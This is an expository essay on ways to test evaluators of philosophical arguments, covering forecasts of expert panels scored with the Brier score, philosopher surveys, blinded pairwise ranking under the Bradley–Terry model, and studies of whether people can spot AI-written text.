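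Predictions about philosophy are often too imprecise to grade clearly. In 2015, the editor of the philosophy news site Daily Nous made five predictions about the state of the profession in ten years' time. When he graded them in *My Crystal Ball* (2025), he marked two as "mixed". One of these was that philosophy would have a greater presence in business, which turned out to be hard to measure. His prediction that a higher proportion of philosophers would be theists was more precise, and he could grade it as false because the most recent survey showed a slight swing towards atheism.

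### How long the tester has to wait

| What evaluators predict | Usual wait | What settles the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A panel's verdict after discussion | Days or weeks | A vote or an average rating |
| A journal or prize decision | Months | Acceptance, or the judges' ranking |
| A repeated survey of the profession | About ten years | The share of philosophers who accept a view |
| The outcome of a past dispute | None | The historical record |

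A panel is the most practical choice, because the tester picks the items and gets an answer quickly. Cooper and colleagues' rating test could have served this purpose if someone had tried to predict the ratings given after the discussion. But a few weeks may be too short for anyone to think of a new objection, and new objections are the main reason to expect a later verdict to be better.

Journal decisions are less suitable because an editor can reject a sound argument for being unoriginal or off-topic, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest that a second committee would often decide differently. A prize jury, such as the judges of the AI Philosophy Competition, at least considers AI-written work directly.

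An organiser can also set up a contest just to settle a forecast. Manifold's *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?* is a betting market on how three judges with philosophy training will rank AI-written ideas against ideas from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. One commenter objected that the organiser could favour the AI by picking dull encyclopedia entries, and suggested that each judge choose the ideas for the next judge. A forecasting test has the same weakness if the tester picks the items after seeing the forecasts.

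Surveys include far more philosophers, but their questions are usually about conclusions. An evaluator might correctly judge that an AI's new argument for free will is excellent and still be wrong to predict that more philosophers will believe in free will, because most philosophers may never read the argument.

### The Brier score

Testers can score the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the group endorses the argument and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 therefore scores 0.04 if the group endorses the argument and 0.64 if it doesn't.

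Lower scores are better, and an evaluator gets the lowest expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. Suppose she believes that an argument has a 70 per cent chance of endorsement. Her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.9, and 0.30 if she reports 1.

Someone can get a respectable score without reading anything. If the panel endorses 70 per cent of the arguments, a person who answers 0.7 every time will score

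0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

An evaluator has to beat 0.21 on this test to show any ability to tell one argument from another. Two imaginary evaluators, Fay and Gus, sort the same 100 arguments into the same two groups.

| | Endorsed by the panel | Fay's forecast | Gus's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 arguments they think stronger | 45 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 50 arguments they think weaker | 25 | 0.5 | 0 |
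| Brier score | | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Fay and Gus discriminate equally well, but Gus is so overconfident that his Brier score is worse than that of someone who read nothing. The Brier score combines discrimination with calibration, so the tester should also report each separately.

If the stronger arguments really had a 90 per cent chance of endorsement and the weaker ones 50 per cent, Fay's 0.17 was the best score anyone could expect, even though it may look only slightly better than 0.21. Like the agreement ceiling, this limit exists because the panel's verdicts depend partly on chance.

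Fay's lead of 0.04 would mean little on a short test. The lead is about 2.4 times its standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by luck) with 100 arguments, but would be only 1.2 times with 25. These figures assume that the panel's verdicts are independent. If twenty arguments about consciousness share an assumption that the panel rejects, they could all fail together, and the tester would learn little more from them than from one argument.

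### Forecasts before and after reading the argument

An evaluator who knows that most philosophers are atheists can predict, without reading an AI's argument for God's existence, that a panel of philosophers will reject it. To separate this knowledge from judgment of the argument, the tester asks each evaluator for two forecasts. The evaluator makes the first after seeing only the argument's topic, its conclusion and a description of the panel, and the second after reading the argument.

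| Evaluator | Brier score before reading | Brier score after reading | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Ivan | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Hana and Ivan's final forecasts are equally accurate. Hana's accuracy came mostly from knowing what philosophers tend to think, while Ivan improved much more by reading the arguments. This doesn't prove that Hana is a poor judge of arguments, since her first forecasts left her less room to improve. The tester can narrow the difference in their first forecasts by telling everyone at the start how often the panel endorses arguments on each topic.

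Some of Ivan's improvement might also come from noticing things that sway the panel but are unrelated to the argument's quality, such as an AI's style. One remedy is to ask which of two objections with the same conclusion the panel will prefer. Critiques 1 and 3 both deny that the Aunt Dahlia argument gets from "is" to "ought", so knowing how many of the panel accept Hume's thesis doesn't help predict which critique they will prefer. The tester can also ask what the panel's main reason will be and compare the answer with the reasons the panel gives.

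Evaluators should also record their own verdict after reading the argument and before making the second forecast. Suppose an evaluator thinks Critique 1 is right but expects specialists to reject it because it is so short. Her forecast will score well even though she missed the mistake. If she later has to decide whether to approve an AI's argument and there is no panel to predict, she will rely on her own judgment, which was wrong about Critique 1.

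An evaluator may also see a real fault that she expects the panel to miss, and a tester who collects only her forecast won't learn of it. Such cases are worth sending to the panel after it has voted. If an evaluator's forecasts always match her own verdicts, she is probably assuming that the panel will think as she does, so her score mostly measures how typical her opinions are.

### How well philosophers predict one another

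The largest test of philosophers' predictions about their colleagues took place in 2009. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked thirty questions of philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports answers from 931 of them. In a second survey, *The Philosophical Metasurvey*, 216 philosophers from the same departments predicted the first survey's results by estimating what percentage of the group would choose each answer, including "other".

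Nearly everyone underestimated how many people would answer "other", so Bourget and Chalmers removed that option and rescaled the remaining percentages to total 100. The average prediction was still wrong by 14.8 percentage points. On a question with two answers, that is like predicting 50 to 50 when the real split is 65 to 35.

| View | Average prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific realism: successful theories describe the world as it is | 67.0% | 86.6% |
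| Some statements are true purely because of what their words mean | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% |
| Atheism | 76.0% | 83.3% |
| Physicalism: the mind is wholly physical | 72.4% | 67.6% |

Many of these errors were shared, so averaging everyone's predictions only reduces the typical error from about 15 points to about 9 on the 40 answers that Bourget and Chalmers list. On four of the thirty questions, the average prediction got the leading view wrong. More often, philosophers correctly predicted the leading view but underestimated its lead.

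On average, they underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4, so they did not simply assume that others agreed with them. But those who held certain popular views, such as the view that we can know some things without relying on experience, tended to predict more accurately. A forecasting test might therefore favour evaluators with mainstream opinions even if they are no better at judging arguments.

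People outside the profession made a similar error about the next PhilPapers survey. Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict what percentage of respondents would say that some future AI systems will be conscious. The combined forecast of 59 people was 52.7 per cent, but the survey result was 39.2 per cent.

A newer study found large differences between groups. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040. The participants also predicted their own group's median answer, and their accuracy affected their pay.

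| Group | People | Average prediction | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |

The philosophers and scientists had the most accurate average estimate, but an average within two points of the truth can hide large individual errors in opposite directions. The professional forecasters were off by about as much as the AI specialists, but there were only seven of them, so this is weak evidence. Caviola and Saad suggest that the AI specialists may have underestimated one another's estimates because people with high estimates keep quiet about them. If so, specialists who discuss an argument in public could give a misleading impression of how they will vote in private, which is another reason for a secret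 ballot.

All these forecasters predicted what people already thought about a conclusion. Predicting how specialists will react to a particular argument could be easier, because the evaluator can check the argument for faults, or harder, because she can't rely on general knowledge of what philosophers think when the argument is new.

### How much philosophers' views change in ten years

In 2020, the PhilPapers survey repeated the thirty questions from 2009 and added seventy new ones. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) compares the 2009 answers with the 2020 answers of 648 philosophers at similar departments, and reports the change as a "swing". On a question with two answers, a swing of 3 points means that one answer has gained 6 points relative to the other.

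Bourget and Chalmers list the ten largest swings, which ranged from 3.1 to 7.5 points. The largest was away from the view that the standard for "knowing" something is the same in every context. Among people who took both surveys, most swings were under 2 points, but these are net figures, so changes of mind in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Much of the change came from younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey. Some of the apparent change may instead reflect who responded, because the response rate fell from 47 per cent in 2009 to 27 per cent in 2020.

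Surveys are a poor target for prediction because the leading views change so slowly. The leading view changed on only two of the thirty questions. Someone who in 2009 gave each leading view a 28 in 30 chance of staying ahead would have had a Brier score of about 0.06, and an evaluator could have done better only by guessing which two would change.

One of the two was whether aesthetic value is objective or subjective. In 2009, the objective view led by 6.5 points. A swing of 3.4 points to the subjective view changed the gap by 6.8 points, just enough to put the subjective view ahead in 2020. Philosophers who wrongly thought in 2009 that most of their colleagues were subjectivists would therefore have been right about 2020 by accident, and only for the comparable departments. In the full 2020 sample, which came from many more departments and countries, the objective view still led by 43.5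 to 40.6 per cent. Whether a forecast comes true can therefore depend on which group the tester named.

Philosophers may change their minds about arguments faster than about conclusions, but neither survey can show whether they do. A tester who wants a ten-year target would do better to have a large group of philosophers rate a fixed set of arguments now and rate them again in 2036.

### Past disputes with hidden outcomes

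Testers can avoid the wait by using disputes that have already ended. An evaluator reads the arguments as they stood at an early stage and predicts what happened next. Bentham's Bulldog describes a related plan by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which developers build several AI systems that form beliefs in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that system philosophical questions. Both methods depend on skill at settled questions carrying over to open ones.

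Philosophy has few large disputes that everyone considers settled, and philosophers already know how those ended. Anyone with a philosophy degree will recognise, for example, Edmund Gettier's short paper, which persuaded most of the profession in the 1960s that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. The tester therefore needs smaller disputes, such as an exchange of journal articles in which one author eventually conceded. An AI or a person can disguise the arguments with new names and examples, and specialists can check that their strengths and faults are unchanged. After the test, the tester asks evaluators whether they recognised the dispute and discards the forecasts of those who did. Evaluators must also work without AI help, because a model's training data may include how the dispute ended.

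The tester should choose disputes by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as taking every fifth exchange in a journal during the 1980s, and include "neither side gave way" as a possible answer. A test that used only disputes that ended would be unrealistic, because evaluators would learn that one side always wins, and in most items the winning argument would be unusually clear.

Even when a philosopher clearly abandons a position, that may not be evidence about who was right. Laurence BonJour gave up the coherence theory of justification, on which beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, after defending it extensively in print. Frank Jackson later rejected his own well-known argument against physicalism. Both concessions deserve attention, because people rarely abandon the views that made their names. But other philosophers still defend the positions they gave up, so a tester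 could use these cases to ask only whether the author changed his mind, not who was right.

### Whether later agreement indicates truth

Predicting specialists' later verdicts is a good test of judgment only if those verdicts tend to be right. Chalmers's 2015 paper on why philosophy has not made more progress centers on convergence to the truth on the big questions. But he and Bourget decline to use their surveys as evidence for any philosophical view, because it isn't clear that philosophy does converge to the truth.

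Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that on many philosophical questions, agreement among philosophers gives us no reason to believe what they agree on. She starts from a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, then the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right. If each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. Agreement is therefore good evidence only if we have reason to think that the people agreeing do better than chance.

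Smith thinks that philosophers are independent enough, since they read one another's work but rarely adopt a view just because someone else holds it. But she doubts whether they do better than chance. People tend to find, produce and accept arguments for what they already believe, and more intelligent people don't seem to do this less. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, and each side was more convinced by the study that supported its view. If philosophers reason like this, they will usually end with the view they started with, whether it is right or wrong. We would already need to know the right answer to tell whether the majority started with it.

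Scientists presumably have the same bias, but Smith denies that her argument undermines agreement in science. Experiments can eventually force scientists to abandon a favourite theory, as they did in the eighteenth century with the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Philosophers have fewer decisive observations and often disagree about what counts as evidence.

Smith's argument weakens forecasts about conclusions more than forecasts about arguments. She accepts that bias is probably weaker on narrow questions, because fewer people have strong feelings about them before studying them. Whether premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument describes a belief is a very narrow question. Testers can also plant flaws in arguments to check whether specialists find them, but they have no similar way to check whether specialists are right about free will. Smith warns that bias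 can still enter a narrow question through other beliefs. For example, a philosopher attached to Hume's thesis may look harder for a fault in an argument against it.

If bias protects existing beliefs, it can't easily explain why people who began on opposite sides reach the same verdict, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement among people who never disagreed. Smith herself uses bias to explain why philosophers with strong convictions rarely convert. A tester can record each panel member's view of the conclusion before the discussion, then give a verdict on the argument the most weight when both sides reach it. The PhilPapers surveys provide little evidence of such agreement, since few views moved much among people who answered twice.

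Some philosophers reject the assumption that philosophy aims at agreement on the truth. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that worries about lack of progress have led some to say that philosophical questions have no true answers, or that knowing the answers isn't a main goal. In the 2020 survey, 56 per cent of respondents named understanding among the most important aims of philosophy, and 42 per cent named truth or knowledge. Smith holds that philosophers make progress when they clarify concepts and learn what the possible answers are. On that view, a tester should ask both whether specialists will accept an argument and whether they will find it illuminating, because an argument can fail and still teach people a lot.

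### Fashion and forecasts that influence the outcome

Philosophers may come to agree because of where they trained. Smith repeats the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most of his contemporaries at Oxford accepted the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and other true statements, while most of those who had studied at Harvard did not. An evaluator could therefore predict an argument's future popularity by finding out which departments were training the most students. Someone in 1921 didn't need to consider whether idealist arguments were good to predict correctly that *Mind* would publish less on idealism under G. E. Moore.

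Testers can reduce the effect of fashion by asking evaluators to forecast how two groups of experts with different training will each judge an argument. An evaluator who expects the argument to succeed with one group and fail with the other is probably predicting taste. Panels should also judge the argument itself, setting aside its topic's popularity as far as possible, because many sound arguments concern subjects that have gone out of fashion.

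Forecasts can also change what they predict. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that a view becomes received wisdom in philosophy when most people believe that most people believe it, whether or not most people actually do. If a website reports an 80 per cent chance that specialists will reject an argument, some of them may not bother to read it. The tester should therefore keep all forecasts secret until the panel has voted, and forecasters should not sit on the panel or advise it. The organiser of the Manifold market similarly promised to stop trading before running the experiment with the judges, so that nobody would treat the organiser's bets as inside information.

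The risk is greatest when the outcome depends on one person. On Metaculus, will_aldred asked *Will David Chalmers believe there is conscious AI before 2030?*, and 18 users gave it a combined probability of 57 per cent. Chalmers could easily see the forecast. The question is also a poor test of judgment, because the answer depends on which systems companies build by 2030 as well as on the arguments.

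Publishing survey results can also make later prediction tests easier. PhilPapers decided not to repeat the metasurvey for its 2020 survey because the first survey's results were already well known. Views had changed so little that anyone who looked up those results could have made good predictions about the original thirty questions.

#### If AI helps to form the consensus

By the time a ten-year forecast is scored, philosophers may have discussed the argument at length with AI systems. This could improve their verdict if the AI finds objections that people had missed, but it could also spread the AI's mistakes. Suppose a panel asks a model about Critique 1, and its answer is as favorable as Claude Opus 4's was. If the panel accepts that answer, an evaluator who made the same mistake will get a better forecasting score than one who saw the fault.

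AI could also slow changes of opinion. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) points out that language models mostly reflect the views in their training text, so they may lag behind a community whose views are shifting. An evaluator who asks a model what philosophers will think in 2036 may get an account of what they thought in the past. If the philosophers consult similar models, the models could move them back towards older views and so make that account accurate.

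If the wait for the specialists' conclusions is short, the tester can split them into two panels and let only one use AI. If the panels disagree about an item, the tester can examine the AI's reasoning on it before scoring any forecasts. Over ten years, AI will probably influence every group of philosophers, and the tester could at best ask them how much they had relied on it. Disputes that ended before language models existed don't have this problem, which is a good reason to use them even though it is hard to hide how they ended.

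## Ranking arguments without knowing who wrote them

In blinded ranking, evaluators read two arguments at a time without knowing who or what wrote either, and choose the better one. The tester then combines everyone's choices into a single ranking. Evaluators can do this straight away, whereas a forecast can't be settled until there is a later verdict. Blinding stops evaluators from marking an argument up or down because of its author, which matters most when some arguments come from people and others from an AI.

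### Preparing the arguments

The tester first collects human and AI arguments on the same question. Both arguments in a pair should defend the same conclusion, as Critiques 1 and 3 do, so that evaluators can't choose the side they agree with.

Verifying that a person wrote an argument has become harder. Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, links to an article in which Amos Wollen objects that some philosophers use AI to write journal articles without disclosing it. Recent articles are therefore a risky source of human-written arguments. Articles from before 2020 are safer, but evaluators may recognise them. The surest method is to pay philosophers to write short arguments under supervision.

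The tester then removes names, acknowledgements, references to the author's other work, and formatting that chatbots favour, such as bullet points. Entrants for the Marc Sanders Foundation's one-time prize in philosophy of mind in 2027 will have to do much of this themselves. The prize permits AI help without requiring it, and entrants must cut anything that could reveal who they are, whether they used AI, or which model they used (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*).

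Length and style are harder to equalise. Cutting a long argument may remove a good reason, and padding a short one may make it dull. An AI could rewrite every argument in one plain style, but it might repair a weak argument or blur a careful one, so specialists would have to compare each rewrite with its original. It is easier to give people and AI the same word limit and edit lightly afterwards.

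Finally, the tester shows each pair in both orders, usually to different evaluators, because some people favour whichever argument they read first.

### From choices to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model gives each argument a strength, written θ (theta). The chance that argument i beats argument j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two equally strong arguments each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger argument's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the evaluators' choices.

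The model can rank arguments that evaluators never compared directly. If A beats B three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C three times in four, the model multiplies the odds to get 9 to 1 and predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten. With 20 arguments, evaluators therefore need to judge only some of the 190 possible pairs, as long as a chain of comparisons links every argument to every other.

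The tester should still check some of the predictions. If A in fact beats C only half the time, evaluators are probably not using a single scale of quality. They might prefer A to B for its rigour but value C's originality just as much.

The tester can also estimate how much being shown first helps an argument, by adding a constant to the strength of the argument shown first. Because every pair appears equally often in both orders, an evaluator who always picks the first argument has little effect on the ranking.

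### Turning a ranking into a test of evaluators

The ranking by itself measures the arguments. If all the evaluators are biased toward long arguments, the long ones will get high strengths, and recruiting more evaluators will only make the mistaken ranking more precise. To measure the evaluators, the tester needs more than the ranking.

The simplest addition is a hidden repeat, in which the tester shows the same pair again, days or several dozen pairs later, with the arguments in the opposite order. An evaluator who tosses a coin will choose the same argument again about half the time, and one who always picks the first argument never will. Testers can use repeats to detect erratic evaluators, but an evaluator can also make the same mistake twice, so consistency is at best part of a score.

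The tester learns more from deliberately degraded versions, because the tester knows which version is better. In Critique 3, the critic explains that the Aunt Dahlia argument works only if premise 2 makes a moral claim. In a slightly worse version, the critic would assert that premise 2 is moral but give no reason. In a much worse one, the critic would say only that there is a hidden moral assumption somewhere in the argument. The tester keeps the three versions equally long by adding sentences that don't affect their quality, and asks specialists to confirm the ranking.

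A tester can degrade an argument without adding an error, by making it vaguer or shallower or by deleting its reply to an obvious objection. Degraded versions can therefore show whether evaluators notice shallow work, which planted flaws cannot.

As with planted flaws, each evaluator should see only one version of each argument. In this test, that version should be chosen at random and paired with an unrelated rival argument.

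| Evaluator | Chose intact arguments over rivals | Chose degraded arguments over rivals | Estimated chance of preferring intact to degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | 70% | 40% | 78% |
| Karl | 55% | 50% | 55% |

The last column comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Jana's odds of choosing an intact argument are 7 to 3, and her odds of choosing a degraded one are 4 to 6. Dividing the first by the second gives estimated odds of 3.5 to 1, or 78 per cent, that she would choose an intact argument against a degraded one. Karl barely distinguished the two. The estimate assumes that intact and degraded arguments faced equally strong rivals on average.

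The tester can also score evaluators against a ranking by a panel of specialists, for instance with Cooper and colleagues' weighted ranking error. The panel has to work blind too. If the specialists knew which arguments came from an AI, their ranking would reflect any bias they had, and evaluators with the same bias would score well.

### Law professors who preferred AI answers

Contract law resembles philosophy in that two opposing answers to a question can both be good. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who all taught from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions that students might ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. One was why someone who makes an offer can't say that silence will count as acceptance.

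Each professor answered ten questions, spending no more than about three minutes on each and preferably doing no research. Two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM is a tool that draws on documents, in this case the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They knew that some answers might come from an AI but not which ones.

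When one answer was human and the other was an AI's, the professors chose the AI's 75 per cent of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, and the least enthusiastic chose them 56 per cent of the time. On average, each professor flagged 12.1 per cent of the human answers and 3.5 per cent of the AI's as harmful to learning.

The Bradley–Terry ranking differed slightly from the raw results. NotebookLM beat every professor head to head except for one tie, yet the model ranked the best professor second, behind Gemini and ahead of NotebookLM. This is possible because the model also takes into account how each did against Gemini.

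The study shows that the AI answers had qualities that this group of professors valued when they couldn't see the source. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part. They wrote their answers in a hurry, so the study doesn't show that AI answers are better than professors' careful work. It also doesn't show that the preferred answers were correct, because the professors chose what to give a student and nobody scored the answers against a key.

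Length may also explain part of the AI's advantage. Salinas and colleagues told both systems to write 50 to 108 words, the range of the middle half of the professors' sample answers, but longer answers still won more often. The researchers measured seven features of the texts, including structure and confidence of tone, and only length had a clear positive link to winning. More readable answers did slightly worse. The AI won more often than these features predicted, so length doesn't explain the whole result, but simple counts of words and phrases may miss much of what makes prose sound authoritative.

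*LAiW* (2023), a test of early Chinese legal models, concluded that its three experts judged answers more by fluency than by legal logic.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors agreed with one another too often to be following private tastes, so they must have shared a professional standard. A rough calculation supports this argument better for some questions than for others. If two professors each independently chose Gemini's answer 75.9 per cent of the time, they would agree on about 63 per cent of pairs. The professors actually agreed on about 77 per cent of pairs for policy questions, but only about 65 per cent for hypothetical cases, the study's closest equivalent to philosophical thought experiments. Any shared standard could also include a preference for polished prose.

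The study provides little evidence about which professors judge well. Salinas and colleagues used the success of a professor's own answers as a proxy for skill at judging, and found that the better writers were about as likely as the others to prefer the AI's answers. But writing a good answer in three minutes is a different ability from recognising one. The researchers could have tested the professors' judgement directly by including answers that subtly misstated a rule of contract law.

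To rank newer models cheaply, Salinas and colleagues replaced the professors with an AI judge, which had agreed with the majority of the other professors as often as the most typical professor did. *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German law problems, gives testers a reason not to use an AI in the same way to produce a reference ranking for evaluators. Its AI judge passed a formal test for replacing an expert when people had written the answers, but failed when AI had written them. The judge's correlation with the expert on whether an answer reached the right result fell from 0.76 to 0.62.

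### Spotting AI writing and judging arguments

Blinding fails if evaluators can recognise AI writing. Several experiments have tested whether people can recognise it, but someone who is good at spotting AI writing may be bad at judging arguments, or the reverse.

For *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a model now long out of date, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. For each question, participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from a set that also included four of the model's, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

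| Group | People | Picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Members of the public | 98 | 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to score 80 per cent. To hide superficial clues, they rejected answers that were much shorter than Dennett's, cut off long ones, and made all the dashes and quotation marks alike. But they missed that Dennett called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model generally used their surnames. The experts did best on the two questions where these names appeared, scoring 80 and 76 per cent.

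These scores measure how well people know Dennett. On the question of whether a robot could have beliefs, only five experts picked his answer and eleven picked one of the model's. Dennett's reply seemed to conflict with some of his early work, and he later said he wished he had added a sentence. An expert could therefore have lost a mark because they remembered that early work. An expert could also have picked Dennett's answer while thinking that one of the others was better philosophy.

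In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people whether they agreed with short texts and whether an AI had written them. Each text gave a verdict on a dilemma, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, and a justification. Thirty people wrote some of the texts, and two older models from the GPT-3.5 family wrote the rest. Qian works at Google DeepMind.

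Participants identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time when the AI texts came from the older of the two models, and 71 per cent when they came from the newer one. The researchers then had an AI shorten the older model's texts and add typing errors. Accuracy fell below 60 per cent but stayed above chance. The word "I" remained a clue to the source. Participants also kept treating typing errors as a sign of a human author, although the AI texts now had about as many as the human texts.

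Participants agreed more with the human texts on questions with no moral content, and more with the AI texts on the most personal dilemmas, such as the one about the bridge. But overall they agreed less with texts they believed an AI had written, regardless of who actually had.

That pattern may not show prejudice against AI, because someone who thinks a justification is cold or foolish may conclude that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues' agreement score is also a poor measure of evaluation, because it averages agreement with the verdict and agreement with the reasons. A participant who would never push anyone off a bridge could lower the score of a text that defends doing so, however well it was argued.

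A tester can separate prejudice from judgment by telling only half the evaluators the true source of each argument. If those evaluators choose AI arguments less often than the others do, the labels caused the difference. The tester can then use the degraded versions to help determine whether the labels improved the evaluators' judgment.

The tester should also check how well the blinding worked by asking evaluators to guess which arguments came from an AI. This question should come after the ranking, because people who are looking for signs of AI may read differently. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants first rated pairs of moral explanations, assuming that people had written them all. They then learned that an AI had written some of them and tried to identify which.

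### One AI idea among three encyclopedia ideas

Jacob Pfau, who runs the Manifold market on encyclopedia-worthy philosophy, designed a very small blinded ranking. Three judges each read short summaries of four unfamiliar ideas, three from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and one from an AI, and rank them by how impressed they would be if a peer had thought of them. Pfau tries to hide which idea is the AI's. The AI passes if at least two judges rank its idea above last place.

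This is a low bar. If the AI's idea is as good as the others, each of the four is equally likely to come last, so it has a 75 per cent chance with each judge. Its chance of passing with at least two of the three is

3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ = 0.84

We can use the odds from the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how often a weaker idea would come last. An idea that loses to a typical encyclopedia idea three times in four is three times as likely to come last as each of the three encyclopedia ideas ranked with it. Its chance of coming last is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50 per cent. Pfau used a different formula, which gives the figures in the last column.

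| AI idea's chance of beating one encyclopedia idea | Chance of passing one judge | Chance of passing the test | Chance of passing by Pfau's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 84% | 96% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 10% | 25% | 16% | 18% |

Pfau's formula treats the AI idea's three comparisons as independent, which underestimates the idea's chance of coming last. An idea that has lost to one rival is probably weak, and so is more likely to lose to the next. The middle columns also assume that judges begin by putting the worst idea last. If judges instead begin by choosing the best and work down, the weaker ideas' chances of passing the test fall from 50 to 38 per cent and from 16 to 8 per cent.

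A pass would therefore be only modest evidence that the AI's ideas were as good as the encyclopedia's, especially since Pfau planned to pick the AI ideas most likely to succeed. The test would show even less about the judges, because each one sees different encyclopedia ideas and nobody can check whether they agree. Pfau could fix this by giving all three judges the same four ideas and a degraded summary of a fifth.

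Pfau planned to run the experiment in late 2025 but doesn't appear to have published a result. Traders put the chance of a pass at 19 per cent shortly before the market was due to close.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

Philosophers are now judging a much larger set of AI-written work. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell organised the AI Philosophy Competition to measure, in a way other philosophers can inspect, how good AI is at philosophy. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January. Entrants could submit up to three essays, each mainly the work of an AI, with a report on how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves.

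The organisers did not mention blind judging when they announced the competition, so the judges may know who entered each essay. Somebody will know, because even an autonomous AI agent needs a human custodian who gives a real name and email address. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an agent called Clips that wrote to Weinberg because it was having trouble with this rule.

Even with names hidden, a judge who reads that an entrant spent weeks guiding the AI might treat the essay more charitably than one produced by a single instruction. To award a separate prize for creative methods, the judges will need to read the entrants' reports on how they produced their essays, but they could rank the essays first.

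All the essays are mainly AI-written, so the competition will rank them against one another rather than directly against human work. The choice of judges may also affect the results. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* notes that the panel leans towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where AI might be expected to do better. The competition could still produce useful evidence about human evaluators if several judges rank the same essays separately and the organisers publish all the rankings.

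### Whether evaluators should know the author

Eric Schwitzgebel, who worked on the Dennett experiment, thinks readers are right to care who wrote a text. In a post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But readers don't have time to check everything, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention and how far to trust the details. He thinks expert authorship is such evidence, because experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not notice themselves, and AI does this less well. He doesn't think an expert's approval of an AI draft is a substitute, because it is easy to let an approximate word pass once it is on the page.

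The more thoroughly a reader checks an argument, the less it matters who wrote it. Suppose that 80 per cent of experts' arguments on some topic are sound, against 50 per cent of an AI's. A reader skims an argument and gets a good impression, which sound arguments give four times as often as unsound ones. She should now be 94 per cent confident that the argument is sound if an expert wrote it, but only 80 per cent confident if an AI did. If the argument instead passes a thorough check, which sound arguments pass 100 times as often as unsound ones, she should be 99.8 per cent confident if an expert wrote it and 99.0 per cent confident if an AI did.

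One commenter on the post said that before AI, they had assumed a difficult passage would make sense if they worked at it. When they read something difficult by Claude, they no longer know whether working at it will help.

Other commenters doubted that experts still write better than the best models. Dale Miller argued that once a leading journal such as *Ethics* has published a paper, it hardly matters whether a person wrote it. Another commenter replied that such papers vary greatly in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than any referee.

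Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of experts' words but pointed out that journals can't verify who chose them. A ban on AI writing would rely on writers' promises and editors' guesses, and it would make reviewing less anonymous. The promises may be unreliable. Another commenter cited a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed any AI help. Some venues ban AI writing anyway, including *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (OSPAIC), a new conference and annual volume.

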